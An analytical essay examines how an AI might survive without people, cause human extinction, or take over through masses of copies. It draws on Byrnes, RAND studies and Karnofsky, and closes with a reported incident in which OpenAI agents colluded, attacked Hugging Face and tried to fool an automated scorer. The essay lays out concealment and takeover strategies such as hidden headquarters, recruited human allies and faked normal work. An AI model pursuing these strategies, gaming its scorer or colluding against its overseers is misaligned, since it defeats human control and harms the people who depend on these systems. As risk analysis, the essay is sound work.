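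Byrnes replied that he had included solar panels so that the AI would not need a grid. He conceded that many household solar systems shut off when the grid fails. But he thought a resourceful electrical engineer could get round this with the electronics already attached to the panels, some wire and a few car batteries, so an equally clever AI with a robot could too. The critic had not realised that the AI in the example was off the grid, and agreed that such an AI could rebuild supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

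I think Byrnes is right on the narrow point about electricity. Una estimated that the North American grid would last about a day without people. An AI that runs only in grid-powered data centres would then shut down, but one with its own solar panels could keep running. It is much less clear whether Byrnes's two robots could go on to rebuild an industry.

### Chips per mind, robot lifetimes and salvage

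Byrnes and his critic disagree most about how much computing power a mind needs. Byrnes guesses that an AI as capable and as fast as a person could run on roughly one consumer gaming GPU, and that developers could train it on one too. He bases this largely on his views about which computations the human brain performs. He expects a new and far more efficient kind of AI to reach this level, probably in 5 to 25 years, and doesn't think large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, ever will. The critic expects the first powerful AI to be inefficient, as early versions of a technology usually are, and thinks people will already have lost control by the time a superintelligence can run on a personal computer.

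If a GPU uses 300 watts and a solar panel averages 60 watts over day and night, a mind that runs on one GPU needs about five panels and a battery, which would fit on the roof of a house. If each mind needs 1,000 GPUs, it needs about 5,000 panels, and the robots must also gather the chips in one place and connect them with fast links. A stock of 100 million GPUs could run 100 million minds at one GPU each, or 100,000 minds at 1,000 GPUs each. Even 100,000 clever minds might be plenty, but the AI could no longer restart from a single house. Today's leading models run on groups of powerful data-centre chips, so Byrnes's scenario is a poor guide to what they could do. It would become more relevant if his guess about future AI is right.

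They also disagree about how long robots would last. Byrnes argues that crude machines can be useful, citing fingerless robots that students built for about $20,000. With a person controlling them remotely, they can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal. He also expects future AI to learn to control an unfamiliar robot within hours, as people do. The student robots are good evidence that a capable mind can make up for bad hands, but weaker evidence about repair, because these chores don't test whether a robot can rebuild a worn gearbox. Lee's worry about robots that break after a few days is more serious in this scenario, since no factory would be sending parts.

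Salvage would help with that for a while. A few robots would have an enormous supply of motors, wire, tools and metal, although they could not always make the parts fit. Batteries would be a weak point because they age even when unused, but an AI could rely on them less by working mainly in daylight. Chips look more durable. Byrnes expects the AI to keep its GPUs clean and well below their rated temperature, so they might last as long as those in the coolest positions in the Titan supercomputer.

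The thought experiment also assumes that every human dies. Byrnes was not claiming that this is realistic, and the thought experiment leaves open whether existing weapons could do it. If even a few thousand people survived near the AI's machines, they could smash its solar panels, and two robots could hardly stop them.

### When the robots multiply and when they die out

Whether the robots can keep going depends on whether they replace their losses. Let *d* be the number of times a year that an average robot fails for good, and *b* the number of robots that each working robot builds or restores in a year. If both rates stay constant, a starting population *N₀* becomes

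*N*(*t*) = *N₀* × e^((*b* − *d*)*t*)

after *t* years. The population grows if *b* is greater than *d* and shrinks if it is smaller. In other words, each robot must on average produce more than one replacement before it fails.

The replacement rate depends mostly on how long the work takes. Suppose each robot can work 6,000 hours a year and spends half of them finding parts, cleaning panels and looking after chips. That leaves 3,000 hours for building and repairing robots. If a replacement takes 1,000 hours, *b* is 3. The table shows what would happen to 100 robots in one year. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these rates for robots that depend on salvage.

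| Average robot life | Hours per replacement | *b* | *d* | Robots after one year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 months | 1,000 | 3 | 2 | 272 |
| 6 months | 2,000 | 1.5 | 2 | 61 |
| 2 months | 1,000 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 months | 400 | 7.5 | 6 | 448 |

Short-lived robots can therefore multiply if they are quick enough to replace. Robots that last six months die out if each replacement takes more than 1,500 hours. Replacements will probably take longer over time, because the robots will use the nearest and most suitable parts first and later have to travel further or make parts from scratch. A population could grow quickly for several years and then collapse when it ran out of one kind of gear or bearing that it could not yet make.

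A very small starting population of robots could also die out by chance, even if *b* is greater than *d*. If failures and replacements happen at random, the probability is (*d*/*b*)<sup>*N₀*</sup>. With the rates in the table's first row, two robots have a 44 per cent chance of dying out, because both may break before they have built enough others. The chance is less than 2 per cent for ten robots and negligible for 100. These figures assume that robots fail independently, but a storm or a shared design fault could still destroy a large group in one place.

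Until the AI can make new chips, its stock can only shrink. Suppose the robots secure 100 million GPUs and 8 per cent of those remaining fail each year, about the rate in Titan's warmest positions. About 1.5 million would be left after 50 years, and the last would fail after roughly 220. At 2 per cent a year, close to the rate in Titan's coolest positions, 36 million would be left after 50 years and the last would fail after about 900. Real chips may fail faster as they age, though spares in storage may last longer. If the critic is right that rebuilding would take at least 300 years, a stock failing at 8 per cent a year would run out before the AI had a working chip industry, but one failing at 2 per cent might just last.

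An AI planning to survive this way would want at least dozens of robots at several sites, with panels, tools and spare parts already in place. That is far more than Byrnes's two robots, but it is far less than a chip factory and much easier to hide, since a few warehouses with solar roofs and repair robots would look like an ordinary business. Heninger's point about detection is therefore much weaker if the AI can survive on salvage while it learns to make chips than if it must rehearse chipmaking before it strikes.

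## RAND's study of how an AI could cause extinction

Byrnes's thought experiment starts after everyone has died. In May 2025 RAND, an American think tank known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published a study of how an AI could cause human extinction. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* is by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. Lathrop had worked on AI and Moon on nuclear war for an earlier RAND survey of catastrophic risks (2024).

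The team counted only the death of every human as extinction, not a collapse of civilisation that left survivors. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone and set aside whether it would try. According to Vermeer's Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove it using nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, three dangers that people already worry about.

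A single workable scenario would refute this hypothesis, but RAND could not prove it by examining three that failed, because an AI might use some other method. The study is most convincing where it relies on physical limits, such as the number of warheads in the world, because these apply to any attacker, however intelligent.

### Nuclear weapons, pathogens and heat

The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Nine countries hold more than 12,000 warheads between them. Even an AI that could launch them all could not hit everyone directly or contaminate all the world's usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Some people would probably survive the resulting nuclear winter.

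An AI might still be able to start a nuclear war. The team considered three ways it might happen, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length. A government might give AI a role in nuclear decisions, an AI might deceive the people who make them, or it might gain unauthorised control of the systems involved. But nuclear war would be an especially bad choice for an AI that runs on the public grid, because it would destroy power stations and kill skilled workers while leaving some of the AI's enemies alive.

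The team was less sure about pathogens. They could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk and could not rule them out. In Scientific American, Vermeer goes slightly further by calling pandemics a plausible extinction threat. The team thought an engineered attack could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves once they saw how deadly the disease was, and the AI would have to reach them some other way. The AI would also need human helpers or very capable robots to do the physical work.

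Climate change came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary warming would not kill everyone, because people could move somewhere habitable, even if that meant going as far as the poles. But factories can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer says a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the mass of plastic the world makes each year, could leave no habitable place on Earth. The team called deliberate heating on this scale a true extinction threat but could not say how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

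An AI that tried to cause extinction by warming the whole planet would not have to search for survivors, but it would have to run a huge chemical industry and hide its purpose. Today that industry needs human workers, so a dependent AI would have to keep them alive, supplied and unsuspecting while the climate got worse.

### The last survivors

A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people would still leave about 820,000 alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, so an attacker would have to kill more than 99.9999 per cent.

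How many people an attack reaches matters as much as how deadly it is. If *N* is the world's population, *r* the share of people the attack reaches and *k* the share of those who die, then

survivors = *N* × (1 − *r* × *k*).

If the attack reaches everyone and kills 99.99 per cent of them, 820,000 people survive. If it kills everyone it reaches but misses one person in a thousand, 8.2 million survive. A deadlier attack would still miss those people. They might be on remote islands, at polar stations, on ships or in villages that closed their roads in time, and the AI would have to find them.

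After the strike, the AI would have to hunt down the survivors. Suppose the 820,000 survivors live in 8,200 groups of 100, and each search of the world finds half of the remaining groups. About eight groups would be left after ten searches, and about one after thirteen. If each search took a month, thirteen would take more than a year, and the AI would probably need longer because the last groups would be the best at hiding. Meanwhile, the survivors could move, warn one another and attack the AI's equipment.

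The AI would also have to keep running throughout the pursuit. The team wrote that after enough deaths, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The suicide objection applies here too, with the added problem that the AI would still have enemies to fight.

Even an AI with its own power supply and repair robots would have to divide the robots' labour. In the earlier example, a robot that lasts six months and takes 1,000 hours to replace has 3,000 hours a year left after salvage and maintenance. Keeping the number of robots steady takes 2,000 of those hours, which leaves 1,000 for searching. If the robots searched for longer, or if humans destroyed some of them, their number would fall.

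An AI might not have to find every person. The team noted that a small population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so humanity could die out even if enough people survived at first. They also thought a capable attacker would probably combine several methods, so no single method would have to kill everyone. Both points make extinction more plausible, but relying on a later disaster takes luck and might take centuries, and combining methods requires the AI to control more systems before anyone stops it.

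### What the AI would need

The team concluded that an AI would need four things, and that an attempt at extinction would fail if any one of them was missing:

1. The AI must have human extinction as its objective.
2. It must control the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. It must be able to persuade or deceive people into helping it and hiding what it does.
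4. It must be able to survive and operate without people to maintain it.

The objective could come from a person. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) distinguishes between people using AI as a weapon and people losing control of it. A group that wanted everyone dead could give an AI its objective and its first helpers, but the AI would still have to complete the extinction after those helpers died. The RAND team thought none of their scenarios could happen by accident, though Vermeer accepts that someone might unintentionally build an AI with all four capabilities.

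To survive without people, an AI would at present need people to build whatever makes it self-sufficient, and the more people it involves, the more likely it is that someone will expose the plan. Suppose each person who knows the plan has a 1 per cent chance per year of revealing it. With 100 people, the AI has about a 37 per cent chance of keeping the secret for one year. With 1,000, the chance is less than one in 20,000.

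An AI could avoid some of this risk by telling its helpers nothing. A worker who installs solar panels at a warehouse does not know what the warehouse is for, so cannot reveal it. This works best for equipment with an ordinary commercial use and less well for a chemical plant that makes an unusual gas in enormous amounts. If companies automate openly, as Cotra expects, the AI might need almost no secret helpers.

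The AI could also meet the two requirements at different times, using people first and doing without them later. It would be in the most danger in between, when it had built enough to look suspicious but still needed people to keep it running. If people became suspicious then, they could stop helping.

### Whether people would notice in time

The RAND team also found that these kinds of extinction threats would unfold slowly enough for people to notice and respond. That seems right for the final stages, when a collapsing population or a rapidly warming planet would be obvious. But people would need to notice the danger while they could still prevent it. Gases that last for centuries would keep heating the planet after the factories that made them closed, so a government that waited for unmistakable harm might act too late.

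To respond effectively, people would usually have to detect that something is wrong, work out who or what is responsible, agree on what to do, and have the means to do it. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI's factories would need eight years to release a fatal amount of gas. If scientists notice the gas after two years and trace it in one more, and governments take three years to agree and one to shut the factories, the response takes seven years and succeeds. If the AI can hide the gas for two more years, the response takes nine years and fails. This is why the team's finding depends on how well the AI can deceive people.

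Isolation during a pandemic is easier because it needs much less coordination. A remote community can close its harbour without knowing who released the disease or asking another government's permission. This is one reason an attacker would find it hard to eliminate survivors.

Finding out who was responsible may be harder. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times with participants playing senior American security officials. Rogue AI agents launched a global cyberattack and also controlled robots, drones and infrastructure such as water and power supplies. The players had to recommend a response to the president. They learned that uncontrolled AI was behind the attack only in the second turn, about a week later in the game, and they still did not know its motives. Smith and colleagues found that an international response depended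 mainly on attribution.

The exercise shows how experienced people might reason with poor information, but its designers chose when to reveal the culprit, so the week's delay doesn't predict how long it would take to identify a real AI. A real AI might be easier to identify than the one in the exercise, or it might leave evidence pointing to a rival country. A government that blamed the wrong country could start a war and take no action against the AI.

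### What people could do to a rogue AI

Switching off an AI might not be simple even after people had identified it. Vox notes that today's models run across several data centres, so a rogue AI might copy itself to other servers before anyone could stop it. Shutting it down could then mean shutting down large parts of the internet. Vermeer told Vox that people propose "wild options" for such a crisis as though they were viable.

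*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined three of these options. Vermeer looked for methods that could work worldwide and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. He concluded that none was likely to be reliable and that each could seriously harm people.

One option is to set off nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Vermeer estimates that about 150 explosions might be needed to cover a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse. Even then, the walls of data centres might protect many of the computers inside, and nobody could know the effect without trying it. The pulse could wreck the power lines that people depend on for water, food and communication. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of an attack and retaliate.

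Vermeer says this option would make sense only if it harmed the AI less than it harmed people's ability to survive and keep fighting. An AI on the public grid might lose power along with everyone else, but one with shielded robots and its own power could recover while people struggled to restore their water supply.

Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but banks, emergency services, traffic control, armies and many industrial systems rely on it. It would also be hard. Governments might try to stop the largest networks from directing traffic, but most of the companies that run them are probably outside the United States. Governments might also disable the servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run these servers have their headquarters in American territory. But other computers keep copies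 of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still. It has more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private networks. Cutting the busiest links would slow an AI that needed to move large amounts of data between its copies. But it would not delete the copies, and people would have to hunt them down without the internet.

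The remaining option is to fight the AI with other software. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread through computers and use up the processing power the AI needs, and hunter/killer AI, which would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. The defenders could give their software whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from many scattered machines. But software independent enough to beat a rogue AI might also be hard to control. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, though nobody has built them and he considers them highly speculative.

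He suggests that governments might combine the options, for example by using hunter/killer AI first and then restricting the internet to keep the rogue AI from spreading again. The combination might still fail, and people would then suffer the harm from several measures at once.

Vermeer's pessimism applies mainly to an AI that no longer needs people. He assumes that the rogue AI can survive without human maintainers and has spread around the world or soon will. He also leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to data centres, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI, although he thinks these are probably essential to an overall strategy. Against a dependent AI, the local measures are much more promising. Power companies could disconnect its data centres, technicians could stop repairing its servers, and suppliers could withhold parts and diesel. Even if it had copies in 50 countries,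 each would need electricity and working hardware. But people would have to know where the copies were, and enough countries would have to cooperate. Cutting off a data centre would also cut off any hospital or bank that used it.

Preparation could make these measures faster and less harmful. Vermeer argues that governments should agree on plans before a crisis, because countries that have already coordinated could respond locally without damaging the whole world's infrastructure. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) recommend better security for model weights, the files that contain a trained AI. An AI needs its own weights to run copies of itself elsewhere.

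People could also protect the things an AI might attack. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses another RAND paper, which is optimistic about designing practical safeguards for American infrastructure against a future superintelligence. The post argues that defences that worked against a hostile superintelligence would also work against a company or government that used one to seize power. They would also spare people from having to find every copy of the AI, but they would have to hold against an attacker that could keep trying.

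The extinction study's recommendations take a similar approach. In Scientific American, Vermeer calls for fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better monitoring for pandemics and more research on AI safety. The first three would help whether the attacker was an AI or a human, even if nobody could tell which. Vermeer opposes halting AI development as a precaution, because people would lose benefits they value to avoid a very uncertain catastrophe.

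### The reply that an AI in control need not hurry

A month after the study, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to humanity's survival, published a reply titled *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). The group's main objections were that the RAND team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three methods they examined, and that they overlooked how attackers usually win, which is by breaking an opponent's ability to resist and then ruling the survivors.

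The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. The Netherlands then surrendered. An AI might likewise take control by killing very few people, or by deceiving or paying people. It could then cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan". According to a reply below the post, an AI in lasting control would have billions of years to carry out its plans.

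The example shows that people can give up long before most of them are dead, but it is a weak guide to what a dependent AI could do. Germany had an army in the Netherlands and factories at home, and it could tell Dutch leaders whom to surrender to and what would happen if they refused. An AI that relied on its opponents' power stations would start from a much weaker position. It would have one advantage over Germany, because outside armies ended the occupation within five years, and people under a worldwide AI government could expect no such rescue.

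If an AI gained lasting control, most of the obstacles in the RAND study would become much smaller. People who did not expect an attack would have no reason to scatter and hide. The AI could order them to build robots and power plants with far less need for secrecy. It might cause extinction without intending to, for instance by letting its industries heat the planet.

One reader objected that the Observatory had changed the question, because the RAND team had deliberately limited their study to methods of killing everyone. The objection is fair, since the Observatory's argument does not show that the team misjudged the effects of nuclear weapons or pathogens, and it includes no worked example of a fourth method. It does show that the team's findings are much less reassuring about takeover than about a sudden attempt at extinction. Researchers usually count more than extinction as existential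 risk. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a scholarly review, explains that the term also covers a collapse from which humanity never recovers and some permanent dystopias. Lasting rule by a hostile AI could qualify even if the AI never killed anyone.

The claim that the AI need not hurry also assumes that its control would last. While it still needed human workers, they could sabotage its machines, rival AIs could appear, and governments could regain power. If it had a 5 per cent chance of losing control each year, it would have about a 60 per cent chance of still being in charge after ten years and 36 per cent after twenty. It would therefore have good reason to become self-sufficient quickly, even if it did not need to kill anyone soon.

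## Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of human-level copies

The Observatory's reply assumes that an AI already has lasting control. Yudkowsky would expect an AI to gain that control by being far cleverer than people, but Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs could also gain it by being numerous enough. Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, led the foundation Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic, where his wife is president. His 2022 blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, considers human-level AIs, no more capable than skilled people, that set out together to overthrow humanity. He thinks they could kill, enslave or contain everyone, because there might soon be about as many of them as there are people.

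In this post, Karnofsky assumes that developers keep building AIs that cooperate against people, and works out what follows. He does not try to show that AIs would want to do this. He likes the argument because it avoids the long dispute about what a superintelligence could do. In a later interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023), he said people could make the entire case for worrying about AI while assuming it will never be smarter than a human.

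### Training one model, running 300 million

Developers train a model once, at enormous expense, and then run copies of it, each of which costs little. A company that has just finished training therefore has enough computers to run a great many copies. Karnofsky took his figures from Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computation a human-level AI would need. He assumed that training would take 10³⁰ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and that one running copy would need 10¹⁴ operations a second:

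10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ per second = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 317 million years.

With as much computation as it had used to train the model, the company could run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky puts that at more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies would not need to sleep, and if they worked around the clock, they would put in as many hours as about 1.3 billion people with full-time jobs. They could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each one.

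Both inputs were assumptions. Karnofsky wanted to describe human-level AI arriving fairly early, around 2036, so he used about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate for the computation needed to run each copy. For training, he used about ten times the computation she expected to be available in 2036. He says her central estimates would have given more copies, but later. For simplicity, he also assumed that one company creates human-level AI in a single training run.

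The date looks reasonable now, since Cotra expects AI to beat the best human experts at remote work by the early 2030s. The number of copies is less certain because it depends on the ratio of the compute used for training to the compute needed to run each copy. If developers reach human level with a thousandth of the training compute Karnofsky assumed, they will have a thousandth as many copies when they finish. Newer models can also reason for longer on hard problems, so a copy that does expert work may need much more compute than one that answers simple questions.

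Two estimates based on what AI does today suggest that Karnofsky's figure for the computing power needed to run each copy is somewhat optimistic but not absurd. The blogger caseymilkweed, in *Compute as People*, estimates that half an hour on an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, does as much as an hour of expert human labour. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so this implies that each copy needs five times as much computing power as in Karnofsky's figure. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, compared the text that OpenAI's models process in a day with the amount a person gets through by reading, thinking and writing. They arrived at about 7 million digital workers, although their summary gives tens of millions. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million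 H100s at the end of 2025, which would run 17 million copies at Karnofsky's rate. Both estimates cover only the tasks that AI can already do, so they do not show how much computing power a human-level AI would need.

### Thirty million chips

Running all the copies at once for a year would take

317 million × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3.2 × 10²² operations a second,

or about 32 million H100s working at full speed. Each H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts once the rest of its server and the cooling are included, so the whole population would draw about 44 gigawatts. Over a year it would use about 390 terawatt-hours, which is 80 per cent of the IEA's estimate for all the world's data centres in 2025.

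Newer chips do more work for the same electricity. OpenAI's computers drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or 1.1 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing, and at that rate the copies would need 35 gigawatts. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the power needed for the world's 15 million H100 equivalents at just over 10 gigawatts. At that rate the copies would need only about 21 gigawatts, though the two estimates may not count the same equipment. The largest AI data centre now running, xAI's Colossus 2, has a capacity of about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's ranking of September 2026. Karnofsky's copies would fill between 22 and 47 centres of that size.

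Nobody has this many chips yet. The world's AI chips now equal about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. That is enough for 200 million copies if the chips ran nothing else. OpenAI has roughly a tenth of the total. The world's stock of chips tripled in 2025, and if OpenAI's stock of chips also tripled every year, the company alone could run Karnofsky's 300 million copies by late 2028. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a detailed scenario of AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use only 6 per cent of its computing power to run a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed, equivalent to 50 million copies at human speed. These projections could easily prove wrong if power stations or chip factories aren't built fast enough, but Karnofsky's numbers no longer look implausible for the 2030s.

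Larger numbers are harder to support. The introduction to the 2023 interview mentions tens or hundreds of billions of copies. If each copy needed as much computing power as Karnofsky assumes, 10 billion copies would need a billion H100s and about 1,400 gigawatts, more than a third of the world's present electricity, so the copies would have to become much more efficient before that many could run.

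The table shows how the result changes with the two inputs.

| Operations to train | Operations a second to run one copy | Copies for one year | H100s needed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 317 million | 32 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 32 million | 32 million |
| 10²⁸ | 10¹⁴ | 3.2 million | 320,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 10¹⁴ | 320,000 | 32,000 |

A smaller training run allows for fewer copies, but they also need fewer chips. The 320,000 copies in the last row would fit in one large data centre.

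The copies in the first row would need dozens of enormous buildings with visible power lines and cooling plants. The owners are also easy to identify. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computers from cloud companies (Epoch AI, *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*). If the copies openly rebelled, a few companies and their electricity suppliers could switch most of them off. Karnofsky accepts that people could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers are, but replies that the copies would first secure somewhere safe.

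### How the copies would get an AI headquarters

Karnofsky expects people to do most of the early work of a takeover. In his scenario, companies run huge numbers of copies because it is profitable, and give them a growing part in business decisions. The copies may also come to operate cars, robots and military drones. A few AIs are caught stealing or breaking into computers, but nobody stops using AI as a result. The hostile copies mostly behave well, just as people planning a revolution avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail. At this stage the copies depend on human labour for everything physical, and they get it without asking because people are building data centres and robots for their own reasons.

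The copies then need what Karnofsky calls an AI headquarters, a property where they can run servers and factories without people shutting them down. He suggests they might recruit human allies by deceiving or threatening them, or by honestly promising to treat them well after a takeover. The copies could give these allies valuable inventions and instructions for making money. The allies would then buy land and rent servers in their own names, so the authorities would see an ordinary business. Small forces have conquered large societies with the help of local allies, but this step needs human labour throughout, to sign the lease, install the machines, connect the power and repair equipment.

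The copies might instead stay on a company's servers, where they would find and exploit security weaknesses to make it look as though every copy was doing the company's work. If 5 per cent of 300 million copies secretly worked for themselves, that would be 15 million copies, and managers might notice only a slightly lower return on their computers than they expected. The company's technicians would do the maintenance. This is the easiest step to take without new human helpers, but it would only hide the copies, because the company could still cut power to the building.

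Karnofsky also thinks the copies could defend territory if they already controlled enough drones, or could persuade a government to protect them. Drones need fuel, ammunition and repairs, so the copies would still rely on soldiers and mechanics. A government's protection would solve more of their problems, since a state can supply power stations and workers as well as an army.

Karnofsky suggests that a huge population of copies could live in a small space, perhaps underground, but the electricity they need limits this. At his running cost, one copy uses about 140 watts, so 10,000 copies would need 1.4 megawatts, and a converted warehouse might house them. A million copies would need 140 megawatts, as much as a large AI data centre, and the site would have to get rid of the heat. A hidden site could therefore hold the equivalent of a very large research institute, but not of a country's population.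 The copies could reach 10 million by spreading across 1,000 warehouses, but each warehouse would need technicians and delivery drivers, any of whom might become suspicious.

From these sites the copies would earn money, buy more property and build factories for robots and weapons. They might also persuade manufacturers to produce many robots with hidden software that lets the copies take control. Factories need more human labour than any other step. Robots that customers buy for ordinary purposes would be much cheaper for the copies, but makers have shipped only a few tens of thousands of humanoids so far in 2026, too few for a strong army.

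The copies would not need to stay hidden until the end. Karnofsky thinks AIs at a headquarters could acquire enough weapons and human allies that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. People would know that these AIs wanted independence but might not realise how dangerous they were. Once they were strong enough, the AIs at the headquarters would attack, and AIs elsewhere would join in. People could switch off the AIs they caught, but would then struggle to get useful work from their own computers and robots. The AIs at the headquarters could use weapons, or hack and disable most of the world's equipment, but either way they would still need people or robots to run the power stations afterwards.

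The final attack might be quick, but the plan as a whole is a campaign, because the copies would probably need years to recruit allies, buy property and build factories, and people could interfere at any point. If the plan has five steps and the copies have an 80 per cent chance of completing each one, they have a 33 per cent chance of completing all five. They could improve those odds by preparing several headquarters at once, although each extra site gives people another chance to discover the plan.

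Karnofsky also considers a world in which people deliberately run very few human-level AIs. He borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's description of such a world as having "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", because anyone with enough computers could create a large AI population. A single escaped AI might make a few copies of itself, recruit some helpers and have them rent servers for what looks like a trading firm. If an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent and runs ten copies, each copy costs 30 cents an hour, and one that earns $3 an hour can pay for itself and nine others. If the number of copies doubled every month, ten would become 1.3 million in 17 months. By then they would be renting 130,000 H100s, and few customers rent that many. A limit on human-level AI would therefore protect people much better if cloud companies also checked who their large customers were.

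### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Karnofsky says little about how the copies would coordinate, except that they could do something as simple as opening email accounts. The first large example of AI coordination came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out long computer tasks on their own, on cybersecurity problems. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The agents had judged some of their problems impossible. They had found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but predicted that an automated scorer might notice, and most of the attackers were trying to find out how the scorer worked so that they could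 fool it.

The agents organised themselves well. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and divided large projects into tasks. One agent issued about 10 per cent of all the assignments on their message board during its active periods, according to Shivam in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, and agents that received work often passed parts of it to others. Cotra, who helped investigate the attack, had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she describes agents that risked failing their own tasks so the group could learn something. Agents also often helped one another when it did nothing for their own results.

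None of the agents told a human. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Some showed restraint. One refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's systems because of the "huge ethical risks", though it kept using the access it had gained.

OpenAI saw signs that agents were coordinating about two months before it grasped their importance, and it missed their main effort for 12 days. Agents began leaving notes for one another during training runs in May, and an OpenAI team noticed one doing so that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alarm about similar activity on 27 June, but staff decided they did not need to stop the test. The agents set up their main message board on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between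 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the attack the next day, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

People kept physical control of the machines throughout. The agents numbered in the hundreds and divided the work among themselves. They ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained administrator rights over part of OpenAI's cloud systems, but they never had a building, a power supply or a technician of their own. OpenAI began to contain them on the day it identified them, and later "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the unreleased model that had led the attack (Fortune, 2026).

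The incident is good evidence for Karnofsky's assumption that copies can coordinate. Nobody told these agents to cooperate, and OpenAI had tried to keep them apart. The incident is weaker evidence that copies would cooperate in a takeover, which would take years and need a goal that outlasted a single test. The agents came from one company, faced similar problems and were trying to fool the same scorer. About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the message board did not take part in the attack on Hugging Face.

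Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating people knew of six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She has in mind a takeover that begins inside an AI company, much like Karnofsky's faked normality. A group of agents would keep itself running in secret, weaken the systems meant to detect it and draw in newer models as the company built them. The company would hand over more of its work, and governments and armies would come to depend on AIs that the group controlled. Cotra thinks agents will probably be able to set up such a group within six months, though that forecast is only about the start of the process, not takeover itself. The group would not need its own power stations or factories until late in the process, because the company would keep paying people to supply it.

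### Rival companies, rival states and dissenting copies

One objection appeals to a balance of power. Many companies and governments have AI, so the hostile copies might meet powerful opposition. If five developers had equally large fleets and only one developer's copies were hostile, people would have four friendly AIs for every hostile one. Karnofsky called this a reasonable objection to many stories about dangerous technology, but thought it would fail if AIs everywhere preferred one another to people. He argued that what matters is the total number and resources of the AIs compared with those of humans.

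The attack on Hugging Face gives the objection some support. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company detected and analysed the intrusion "largely with AI of our own". It first tried leading models from other developers, but their safety rules stopped them from analysing the attack. It then turned to GLM, another developer's model, as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports. The defence worked, and GLM did not side with the attackers, although nothing suggests that they tried to win it over.

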